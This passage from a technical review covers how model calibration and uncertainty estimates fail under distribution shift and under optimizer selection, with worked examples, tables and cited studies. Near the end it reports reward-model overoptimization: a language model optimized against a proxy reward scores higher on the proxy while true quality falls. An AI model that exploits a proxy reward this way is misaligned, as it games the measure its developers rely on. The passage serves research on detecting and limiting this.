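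The improvement comes from two errors that offset each other. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. Suppose a model is underconfident by 9 points on clean images, and a severe corruption raises its confidence by 12 points relative to its accuracy. It ends up overconfident by only 3 points. Recalibrating the model on clean images first removes the underconfidence, so the same corruption leaves it overconfident by 12 points.

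Recalibration can make a model's calibration worse on strongly shifted images. Temperature scaling on clean images cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.4% to 1.6%. But it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth severity level and by 3.4 points at the fifth, and the three other recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at both levels. The older ResNet and vision transformer still gained from recalibration on the two sets of naturally shifted images that Hekler and colleagues tested. A low ECE at a single severity can mean that a model is passing from underconfidence to overconfidence. To detect this, a tester needs the signed difference between confidence and accuracy at several severities.

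### Satellite images and changing rankings

Developers train a *foundation model* on a very large, general dataset and then adapt it to many tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one untrained baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its outputs for four satellite-image tasks. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

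| Clouds | Mean accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |

At severity 5, clouds cover the whole image, so no model can be expected to stay accurate. A calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to match, but almost none of these models did. The satellite encoders were more overconfident than the photograph encoders for every corruption and severity. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' outputs changed less when an image was corrupted, which may be why the classifiers on top of them stayed confident. This evidence is only correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, was the least likely of all to make confident errors on strongly altered images even though its outputs changed little. The two groups also differ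 in architecture and size, so the result does not show that satellite pretraining causes overconfidence.

The encoders' ECE ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under severity-3 clouds, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.07. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.39. With 16 encoders, anything below about 0.36 is compatible with no relation. Part of the instability probably comes from noise in the clean ranking. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, and at that size sampling error alone could give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of around two points. Half of the encoders had a clean ECE between 2% and 3%, so the order within this group means little.

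By contrast, the models' ranking by calibration error at severity 3 predicted their ranking at severity 5, with a correlation of 0.72. If this holds more widely, a developer who cannot get labels from the most distant region can still use labels from a moderate distance to choose between models. The ranking does not measure the size of the error, which kept growing with severity.

None of the usual remedies restored calibration. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the satellite encoders' ECE at 40% under clouds of severity 3. Averaging five classifiers lowered the ECE for 11 of 15 encoders at that severity, but by at most nine points. All five shared the same fixed encoder, which limits how much they can disagree. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Abstaining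 on the least confident tenth of images raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to about zero as severity increased.

### Realistic shifts

Artificial corruption makes it easy to vary severity, but real shifts may have different effects. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, hospitals, camera locations and ways of staining tissue. Each task compares source images with shifted ones, without intermediate steps, so the study shows which methods work better under shift but not how calibration changes with distance from the training data.

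Recalibration worked best under shift when the calibration set included some images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. With these photographs, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, even on medical scans, which look nothing like textures. The photographs probably help because they belong to none of the classes, which pushes the fitted temperature up and lowers confidence on every input. This improves calibration if the model is overconfident under shift, but it can make the model underconfident on familiar images. On five of the eight tasks, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on data from the training distribution. Lowering confidence might worsen calibration on both kinds of data for a model like ConvNeXt,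 which starts out underconfident.

For ensembles, the texture photographs often worsened calibration under shift. Averaging members that disagree already lowers confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. Individual foundation models were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both source and shifted images. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that pretraining rather than size explained this advantage.

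### Has the model seen the "unseen" inputs?

The advantage of foundation models is hard to interpret as evidence about calibration far from the training data. In one of the eight tasks, the source contains photographs and the target contains other kinds of image, such as drawings. One of the foundation models, CLIP, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, which almost certainly included drawings. The shift is real for the small classifier that Roschewitz and colleagues trained, but the model as a whole was probably trained on many similar images. Good calibration on the drawings therefore doesn't show that the model will be calibrated on inputs that are new to it.

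Hekler and colleagues found some evidence that such familiarity matters. When they fine-tuned models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that these models were robust on ImageNet because of their training, particularly on large amounts of similar data, and not because of their architecture. But the amount of pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the older vision transformer was pretrained on a comparably large version of ImageNet and still became more overconfident under shift. Training on millions of satellite images also didn't keep the satellite encoders calibrated on corrupted ones.

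A tester can rarely search all of a large model's training data for similar inputs. Examples that were collected after the model was trained, or never published, are more likely to be new to it, although the training data may still have included similar ones. The cleanest option is to train a model from scratch on data the tester controls, but the results may not apply to larger models.

### Test sets chosen because models fail

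Some difficult test sets contain only inputs that an earlier model got wrong, which makes models look overconfident whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. If researchers make a new benchmark from the 200 questions it got wrong, the selection alone makes the model overconfident by 80 percentage points, because its confidence on those questions is still 80% but its accuracy is zero.

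The selection also affects other models that make similar mistakes. Suppose a second calibrated model also has confidence 0.8 on all 1,000 questions and gets 100 of the selected 200 wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 50%, so it appears overconfident by 30 points. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would get only 40 of the 200 wrong, and its confidence would match its accuracy.

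ImageNet-A, one of the naturally shifted sets that Hekler and colleagues used, contains 7,500 photographs that its creators selected because ResNet-50 models misclassify them. ResNet-50 is also one of the three older models in the comparison, so its severe overconfidence on this set partly results from how the photographs were selected. The other older models may share some of its errors. The comparison on ImageNet-V2 is more convincing because that set's creators collected new photographs by the original ImageNet procedure. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the recent models was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original images, while that of the older models was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

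Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for language models, has a similar problem. It excludes questions that leading models of the time answered correctly, so those models' high calibration errors are partly a result of the filter. Later models weren't used to filter the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes. Testers can avoid this problem by selecting inputs using a property that doesn't depend on any model's answers, such as length or date.

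### Prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues avoided both problems in their preprint, which used twelve methods to produce 95% prediction intervals on seven public datasets. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew every training example. For six of the datasets, they chose test inputs by a physical quantity or by date. For the seventh, which covers jet engines, they split the data by kind of fault.

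| Dataset | Outcome | Source | Hard-shift target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Low and moderate relative speeds | Higher relative speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
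| Jet engines | Remaining life | One kind of fault | The same fault and a second one |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The test had three levels. The first drew its examples from the same population as the training data. The second, *soft shift*, used the overlapping split described above, with a separate design for the jet engines. The third, *hard shift*, used the targets in the table. In the first five datasets, hard shift is extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs mostly overlap but their relation to the outcome changes, for example because an air sensor ages and reacts to cold weather. Every test was repeated with five random seeds.

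The table shows each method's average results. "Worst group" is the subgroup of each dataset with the lowest interval coverage, such as the fastest-moving ships. Width is a share of the outcome's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
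| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
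| Conformal quantiles, boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantiles | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

The last method can abstain, and its results count only the inputs it answered. Its hard-shift figures come from the four datasets where it answered at least one input.

Without shift, all four conformal methods had an interval coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset, as their guarantee implies. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only moderately, but for most methods it was five to ten points lower in their worst group. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always answer had mean coverage between 40% and 75%. Nine of them lost between 32 and 48 points on average. The two Gaussian-process methods lost less, but their coverage varied widely between datasets. The conformal version covered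 100% on Concrete and 32% on Yacht.

Interval coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. Across the 11 methods, it averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Coverage also tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across all combinations of method and dataset. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power plant dataset and by a factor of 70 on Yacht. A few labels from the target can therefore give an early warning, because detecting a rise in prediction error takes fewer labels than estimating interval coverage well.

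On the air-quality data, all the methods checked on held-out hours from before December had interval coverage of 93% to 97%. The Gaussian process's coverage was 69% to 74% in every month from December to March, with no gradual decline that could have served as a warning.

The study doesn't establish which method is best. Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each dataset by the Winkler score, which combines interval width with a penalty for misses. Under hard shift, the average ranks ran from 4.4 for the quantile forest to 7.9 for boosted trees with a normal distribution. If all 11 methods were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four places between the best and worst average ranks over seven datasets, slightly more than the 3.5 observed. The study's formal test found no difference (p = 0.63), but seven datasets are too few to show that the methods are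 equally good. The best score on a dataset can also be poor, as on Yacht, where the conformal Gaussian process scored best even though its intervals missed two thirds of the true values.

### Why the intervals failed

A tree model sorts inputs by thresholds, such as whether a building's glazing exceeds 20%, and predicts from the training examples in the same group. Any input beyond the last threshold falls in the outermost group, so the prediction and interval stop changing as inputs move further out. In the Energy data, heating load rises with glazing. At 40% glazing, the average load was 25.4 kWh/m², but the quantile forest still predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%. For all the tree methods that give a prediction for every input, the intervals covered only 2% to 4% of the true values on this dataset and none on Yacht. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it widened the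 intervals by an amount suited to the source data.

Gaussian processes return to their prior far from the data, so their intervals widen by an amount that depends on the kernel. This gave them the highest interval coverage of the methods that always give a prediction, but also the widest intervals. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process reached 100% coverage on Naval, but its intervals were valid but useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Tuning on source data replaced this kernel with one that assumes a rougher function, and coverage fell to 80%, and from 100% to 54% for the conformal version. On Energy, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%, and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version.

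Ensembles mostly ranked their errors correctly but understated their size. For the ensemble of five networks, the rank correlation between interval width and actual error had a median of 0.65 across datasets under hard shift, but average interval coverage was 60%. If errors are normally distributed and a 95% interval contains 60% of them, the true standard deviation is about 2.3 times the stated one. An agent that subtracts twice the stated standard deviation would then subtract less than one true standard deviation. A risk-coverage curve would not reveal this understatement. Multiplying all the widths by a constant could correct it, but the constant would have to come from target labels or from assuming that the constant that is right for the source is also right for the target. Lawal and colleagues tested neither. Rescaling can't make the tree methods' widths informative, because they had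 little relation to the errors, with a median correlation of at most 0.23.

### When the conformal method abstains

Weighted conformal prediction abstained, meaning it returned an infinite interval, on an average of 85% of hard-shift inputs. In the five extrapolation datasets, the average was 98%. The table gives the effective sample size (ESS) of the calibration labels and the abstention rate for both kinds of shift.

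| Dataset | ESS, soft | Abstained, soft | ESS, hard | Abstained, hard | Interval coverage of hard-shift answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

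Abstaining is the right response to extrapolation, since the source labels contain no information about errors there. But the few answers the method does give can still be wrong. On Concrete, it answered about eight inputs per run, and its interval coverage on these was 67%. Five runs give roughly 40 answers, so even if these were independent, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, still far below 95%. Coverage was close to 95% on the jet engines and the air-quality data, but this was not guaranteed, because weights based on inputs cannot correct for a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs.

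Under soft shift, the method abstained often only where the ESS was below 40. To check whether poorly estimated weights caused this, Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with exact weights on the six datasets where they could calculate them. The method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights, compared with 26% with estimated weights, so the cause was a shortage of relevant labels. They recommend reporting the ESS with every use of the method, but their hard-shift results show that this is not enough. On Concrete, Energy and Yacht, the ESS was higher under hard shift than under soft shift, yet the method abstained far more. The ESS can look acceptable even when no source label resembles the target, as Afrin and Shihab's audit also showed.

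### Tuning on source data

In every run, Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on a held-out part of the source training data. They also ran each method with default settings to check whether settings that did better on the source also did better after a shift. The improvement in Winkler score on the source had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on new data from the same population, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 59%, 58% and 49% of cases, respectively.

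The average effect of tuning under hard shift was close to zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. Changing the kernel improved the conformal Gaussian process's Winkler score by 60% on Energy and worsened it by 419% on Naval. A developer with only source data could not have known which would happen. D'Angelo and Henning's example in the first section had the same problem, since source data favored the periodic kernel but could not show whether the pattern continued. Lawal and colleagues advise reporting results for several kernels or architectures, instead of only the tuned one, where extrapolation is likely.

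Each dataset in their preprint has one shift variable, one threshold and one degree of soft shift, so the results give three points rather than a curve of calibration against distance. Four of the seven datasets come from simulators or a towing tank, and only the air-quality data come from a device in use over time. All the models were small, trained on at most 3,000 examples, and predicted a single number. Tree models and Gaussian processes should extrapolate the same way on other data, because this follows from how they work, but the percentages are specific to these datasets and thresholds. The study did not test large pretrained networks such as reward models.

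## Why average calibration does not carry over to inputs an optimizer selects

Calibration can fail even on familiar inputs if an optimizer chooses among them, because its choices are not random. Suppose a reward model predicts ratings for 10,000 responses from the same population as its test data and gives each a 95% interval. The intervals are calibrated, so 9,500 contain the true rating. Of the 500 that miss, 250 lie above the true rating. An agent then selects the 100 responses with the highest predicted ratings. If these overestimates are large enough, they make up all 100, and interval coverage among the selected responses is 0%, even though it is 95% over the whole pool.

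This is a hypothetical worst case, but it shows that an average guarantee implies little about a small selection. The model can guarantee 95% coverage in every possible selection of 100 only if its intervals miss at most five true ratings in the whole pool, which requires 99.95% intervals. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) describes a published method that widens intervals by the same rule. If errors are normally distributed, the 99.95% intervals are about 1.8 times as wide as the originals. They are also hard to check, because 10,000 labels should contain only about five misses.

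Yekutieli also simulated a less extreme case. He drew 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary 95% intervals around the measurements contained 95.1% of the true effects. For the 932 measurements farthest from zero, they contained only 65.4%, while the widened intervals contained 95.4%.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also makes the predicted value of the chosen option too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by that amount on average.

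The disappointment is smaller if one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then affect the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the disappointment as 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

A larger search makes the problem worse. Suppose many responses all have a true rating of 6, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest predicted rating averages 7.3 among 100 responses and 7.9 among 10,000.

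*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the choice may still be sound. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though its value is overestimated. If their reliability differs, another option may be better. Suppose true ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. One response has an estimate of 7 with a standard error of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 2. Adjusting for the known distribution of ratings lowers the first estimate to 6.9 and the second to 5.6, so the first response is the better choice.

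### Why an exact posterior survives selection

Smith and Winkler propose that adjustment as the remedy. The decision-maker updates a prior over the true values with the estimates, then ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior and the likelihood are correct and the calculation is exact, the posterior for the selected option is still calibrated, however many options there are.

The reason is simple. Let D be all the data that the search uses, and suppose the search picks option i by some rule based on D. Anyone who knows D already knows that the rule picks i, so learning this adds no information:

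P(true value of i | D, the search picks i) = P(true value of i | D).

If the posterior gives a selected option an 80% chance of being good, it is good in 80% of such cases. The statistician Philip Dawid argued this in 1994. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result by writing out the densities. Selection divides both the joint density of parameter and data and the density of the data by the probability of being selected, so that probability cancels in the posterior.

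Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, demonstrated this with simulated drug trials. The true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 2, so the posterior mean is one fifth of the measured effect. The slope relating true to measured effects was 0.19 for drugs picked at random and 0.20 for drugs with the highest measurement out of ten. In this setting, the highest of ten measurements averages 3.4, but its posterior mean averages 0.7, the same as the average true effect, because the posterior mean is already shrunk to allow for extreme measurements before any are selected.

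The posterior must use everything that influenced the selection. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, studied ten drugs from one chemical class, where half the variance in true effects is common to the whole class. Suppose the best drug has a measured effect of 3.25. A posterior based on that number alone has a mean of 0.65. The mean falls to 0.40 once the posterior also accounts for the other nine drugs doing worse, which suggests a weaker class. Conditioning on all ten measurements leaves no selection bias.

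Discarded results matter for the same reason. In another of Yekutieli's examples, students' abilities and the errors in their test scores both have a standard deviation of 1. If a college admits only students with positive scores, a student who scored 1 has an expected ability of 0.5, the same as without selection. Yekutieli contrasts this with a case equivalent to letting every student retake the test until the score is positive and recording only that score. A recorded score of 1 then implies an expected ability of 0.10. A developer who reruns a noisy evaluation until a response passes must likewise account for the failed runs.

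The Bayesian argument also applies to gradient search and to inputs far from the data, because it does not depend on how the search works. But its guarantee holds on average over the true functions that the prior could have produced. A single application has only one true function, and the predictions at many selected inputs may be wrong together, as in Young's hidden-bit example.

### What goes wrong with an approximate posterior

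The argument fails if the model's posterior is not the true conditional distribution given the data. Write a model's predicted value for a candidate as

prediction = correct posterior mean + error.

With exact inference, the error is zero for every candidate, so selecting candidates by their predictions introduces no bias. With a wrong prior or an approximate calculation, positive and negative errors may still cancel over the pool, in which case a test on randomly drawn candidates will show no bias. Choosing the highest prediction favors positive errors, so the errors no longer cancel.

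A prior that looks cautious can cause this. Suppose the model in Senn's setting assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. It then halves each measurement when it should divide by five. The table shows approximate results for the candidate with the highest prediction. With the correct prior, the average overestimate would be zero and interval coverage would be 95% in every row.

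| Candidates searched | Average overestimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 58% |

A test without selection would suggest that the intervals are slightly too wide, but after a search over 10,000 candidates, they miss more than two fifths of the true values. The same problem appears in Yekutieli's simulation with a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible. The Bayesian intervals under that prior are the same as the ordinary intervals, which contained only 65.4% of the selected effects. With the correct prior, the intervals contained 888 of the 932 selected effects, or 95.3%.

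More flexible priors can reduce the damage. Mudd and colleagues at Meta let the strength of the adjustment vary between experiments. Their method always did better than taking the estimates at face value in simulations with a wrong prior mean, unexpectedly large effects, or selection on a second quantity that the analysis ignored. On 167 real experiments that had been run twice, it reduced the average error by 21% compared with face-value estimates, although the 90% intervals of both methods had coverage close to 90%.

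Large collections of past experiments make such priors possible because they show how big real effects usually are. For a neural network far from its training data, the source labels may not show which prior is realistic. As in the two-worlds argument, two priors can agree wherever there are labels and disagree where the search ends. The usual approximations, such as ensembles and dropout, add their own errors.

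### Why penalizing uncertainty can make selection worse

An agent that maximizes expected rating and has an exact posterior can choose the response with the highest posterior mean, with no penalty for uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the stated standard deviation is useful mainly as protection against a wrong posterior, but the standard deviation comes from that same posterior. An agent that applies this penalty therefore favors responses with understated uncertainty as well as those with overestimated ratings.

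Suppose 10,000 responses have a true rating of 6, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 for 1,000 responses and 1.2 for the other 9,000. Its 95% intervals contain the true rating for 67% of the first group and 98% of the second, so coverage over the pool is 95%.

If the agent takes the 100 highest predictions, about ten come from the group with understated uncertainty, in line with its share of the pool. If it first subtracts twice the stated standard deviation from each prediction, predictions in that group drop by 1 point and the others by 2.4. About 78 of the top 100 then come from the understated group, and essentially all 100 intervals miss the true rating.

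The example is unfavorable to the penalty because none of the differences in stated uncertainty are real. When they are mostly real, the penalty removes many overestimates, as it did earlier when the model gave response B a standard deviation of 3. To find out which case applies, a tester has to measure calibration among the responses the agent selects using the penalty, because the top predictions without the penalty are a different set.

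### How quickly best-of-n uses up labels

In *best-of-n* selection, a developer draws n responses to a prompt from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on how far the true quality of the chosen response falls short. The bound grows with the reward model's largest error, so it can be large even when the average error is small.

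Existing labels can still be used to test calibration on the chosen responses, because the density ratio has a simple form. Let u be a response's percentile, meaning the share of the language model's responses to that prompt that score lower. If scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n responses fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ. The percentile of the winner therefore has the density

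d(uⁿ)/du = n uⁿ⁻¹.

The density before selection is 1, so the density after selection is also the weight w(u) of a labeled response at percentile u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the same formula. With n = 100, a response at the top has a weight of 100, and the top 5% of responses have 99.4% of the total weight.

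The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

∫₀¹ n² u²ⁿ⁻² du = n² / (2n − 1).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of labels divided by this average, so for N labels it is about

N (2n − 1) / n²,

which is roughly 2N/n for large n. The formula agrees with Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, who gives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). That divergence is the average squared weight minus one. If scores can tie, Mroueh's expression is an upper bound, so the effective sample size is at least as large as the formula gives.

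The table applies the formula to 10,000 labels. The standard error is calculated for an estimated accuracy of 70%. The last column is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far optimization has moved the distribution of responses. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Effective sample size | Standard error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
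| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1.1 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 199 | 3.2 points | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 points | 5.9 |

When n rises from 100 to 1,000, the KL divergence grows by less than two thirds, but the effective sample size falls by a factor of ten. Relevant labels can therefore be severely scarce even when the KL divergence is modest. The effective sample size also implies that 199 new labels on best-of-100 responses would be about as informative as the 10,000 old ones.

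These figures hold if the labeled responses are random draws from the same language model, on the same kinds of prompt, and the tester knows each percentile exactly. Small errors in the percentile matter because, at n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 37 and one at the 98th has a weight of 13.5. Estimating percentiles this precisely takes many extra responses per prompt, but these only need to be scored, not labeled by people.

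### Searches that leave the labeled data behind

Best-of-n can only return responses that the original language model produced, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Gui and colleagues and Mroueh both explain that the ideal solution under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In theory, then, reinforcement learning also reweights the original model's responses.

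In practice, the weights can become too uneven to use. If scores are normally distributed under the original model, the average squared weight of the ideal solution is e raised to twice the KL divergence. At a divergence of 3.6, 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 7, compared with 199 for best-of-100 at the same divergence. At a divergence of 10, a tester would need nearly 500 million labels for an effective sample size of one.

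A trained model may also differ from the ideal solution in ways that the estimated KL divergence does not reveal. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that did not appear in their KL estimates. An optimized model might produce responses whose length or style is absent from the labeled sample, even if the original model could in principle have produced them.

Gradient search over proteins or materials has no such link to an original distribution. It can end at designs unlike any in the source data, where reweighting that data does not help.

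### Functions that are easy to learn but hard to optimize from samples

Research on offline optimization gives a more general reason why average accuracy is not enough. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some functions are easy to learn on average and easy to optimize when they can be queried freely, yet no algorithm can find a good solution from a reasonable number of random samples.

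One of these proofs, by Balkanski and Singer, concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and among the easiest to minimize. Their functions take values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict such a function accurately on average from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. But no algorithm can use that many samples to guarantee a solution whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on a hidden division of the dimensions into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the crucial part of that division. A model can therefore predict nearly every sampled value well, including those in a test on new samples, without containing the information needed to find the minimum.

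These are worst-case constructions, so they do not show that typical design problems are this hard. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more widely applicable upper bound on how often a model ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The bound is the sum of four terms: the ranking error on the training data, a term for the model's complexity, a term for sampling error, and the mismatch between the training pairs and pairs that include a near-optimal design.

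More data from the same source shrinks the sampling term but not the mismatch. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.037 with 10,000 training examples and 0.0037 with a million, while the mismatch can be as large as 1. Measuring the mismatch requires knowing how the model ranks near-optimal designs, which are often missing from the data. Lyu and colleagues call the mismatch the dominant source of error and report that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic extrapolation if the best designs lie too far from the data. Because the result is an upper bound, a large mismatch does not prove that a particular model will fail.

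They also argue that developers should train models to rank designs rather than predict their values. Their method did better than twenty existing ones in their experiments. Better ranking may help find good designs, but it does not make the predicted values or uncertainties correct.

Qian and colleagues propose requiring the model to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits on its way to a solution. This requirement is weaker than accuracy everywhere but better suited to optimization. They prove that it is sufficient for several standard algorithms, including gradient descent on convex functions, where the model must predict the gradient accurately along the path. The proofs do not cover neural networks or language models.

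The optimizer's path depends on the model, so a developer usually learns which points matter only after running the search, and the offline data may contain no labels near them. If the developer then labels some of these points and retrains the model, the next search may follow a different path, so calibration on the old path does not guarantee calibration on the new one.

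## Stand-in judges, simulators and new labels for optimized inputs

Testing calibration on the inputs an optimizer arrives at requires labels from a source other than the model under test. The labels can come from a simulator or a laboratory for a wing or a protein, and from a larger reward model, an automatic check of the answer, or people for a language model's response. These sources differ greatly in cost, and any of them can be wrong on these inputs.

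### Gold models

A *gold model* is a larger or better-informed reward model that stands in for human judgment in an experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design, and *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes and repeats it. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train a proxy reward model on those labels. They then optimize a language model against the proxy. The gold score rises at first, but past some point it falls as this optimization continues. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

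The design suits tests of uncertainty because gold labels require only computing time, so a tester can score every response at every stage of optimization. A gold model also gives an exact preference probability for any two responses, so the tester can calculate the proxy's regret on each pair. With two human labels per pair, the tester can estimate only the average regret over many pairs.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used a gold model with 13 billion parameters and a proxy with 7 billion. They optimized a language model on two tasks, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, and saved its responses every ten training steps. For each response, they compared the proxy's score with the gold score and calculated an uncertainty from e, the vector that the proxy's last layer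 produces for that response:

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢ eᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the responses in the proxy's training data, λ is a small constant, and b sets the scale. U is large when e points in a direction that is rare among the training responses. Suppose the squared components of the training vectors add up to 10,000 along one direction and 100 along another. A new vector then has ten times as much uncertainty if it points in the second direction as it would in the first.

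On both tasks, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. An ensemble of three smaller reward models did worse. On the summaries, its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help.

These results show that U rises with the gap, but not that its size is right. The theorem behind U assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the proxy's error by U plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. U and the gap also both grew during training, so the number of training steps would have correlated with the gap too. A harder test would compare responses from the same step and check whether the proxy's overestimate is larger for those with higher U.

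Zhang and colleagues also used U to train language models on real human preferences, and had GPT-4 and people judge the results. On the summaries, a model trained with a penalty for each response's uncertainty won 50% of comparisons against an ordinarily trained model and lost 30%. Their own method, AdvPO, maximizes the average reward under the least favorable last-layer weights that are still plausible. Against the same baseline, it won 75% and lost 18%. But AdvPO also steers the model towards good reference responses. When the baseline was also steered this way, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, so much of its advantage probably came from the references.

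### When uncertainty levels off too early

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues found a failure that a test at a single optimization strength could miss, reported in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024). They built ensembles of five reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and measured the ensemble's uncertainty as a language model moved away from its starting point.

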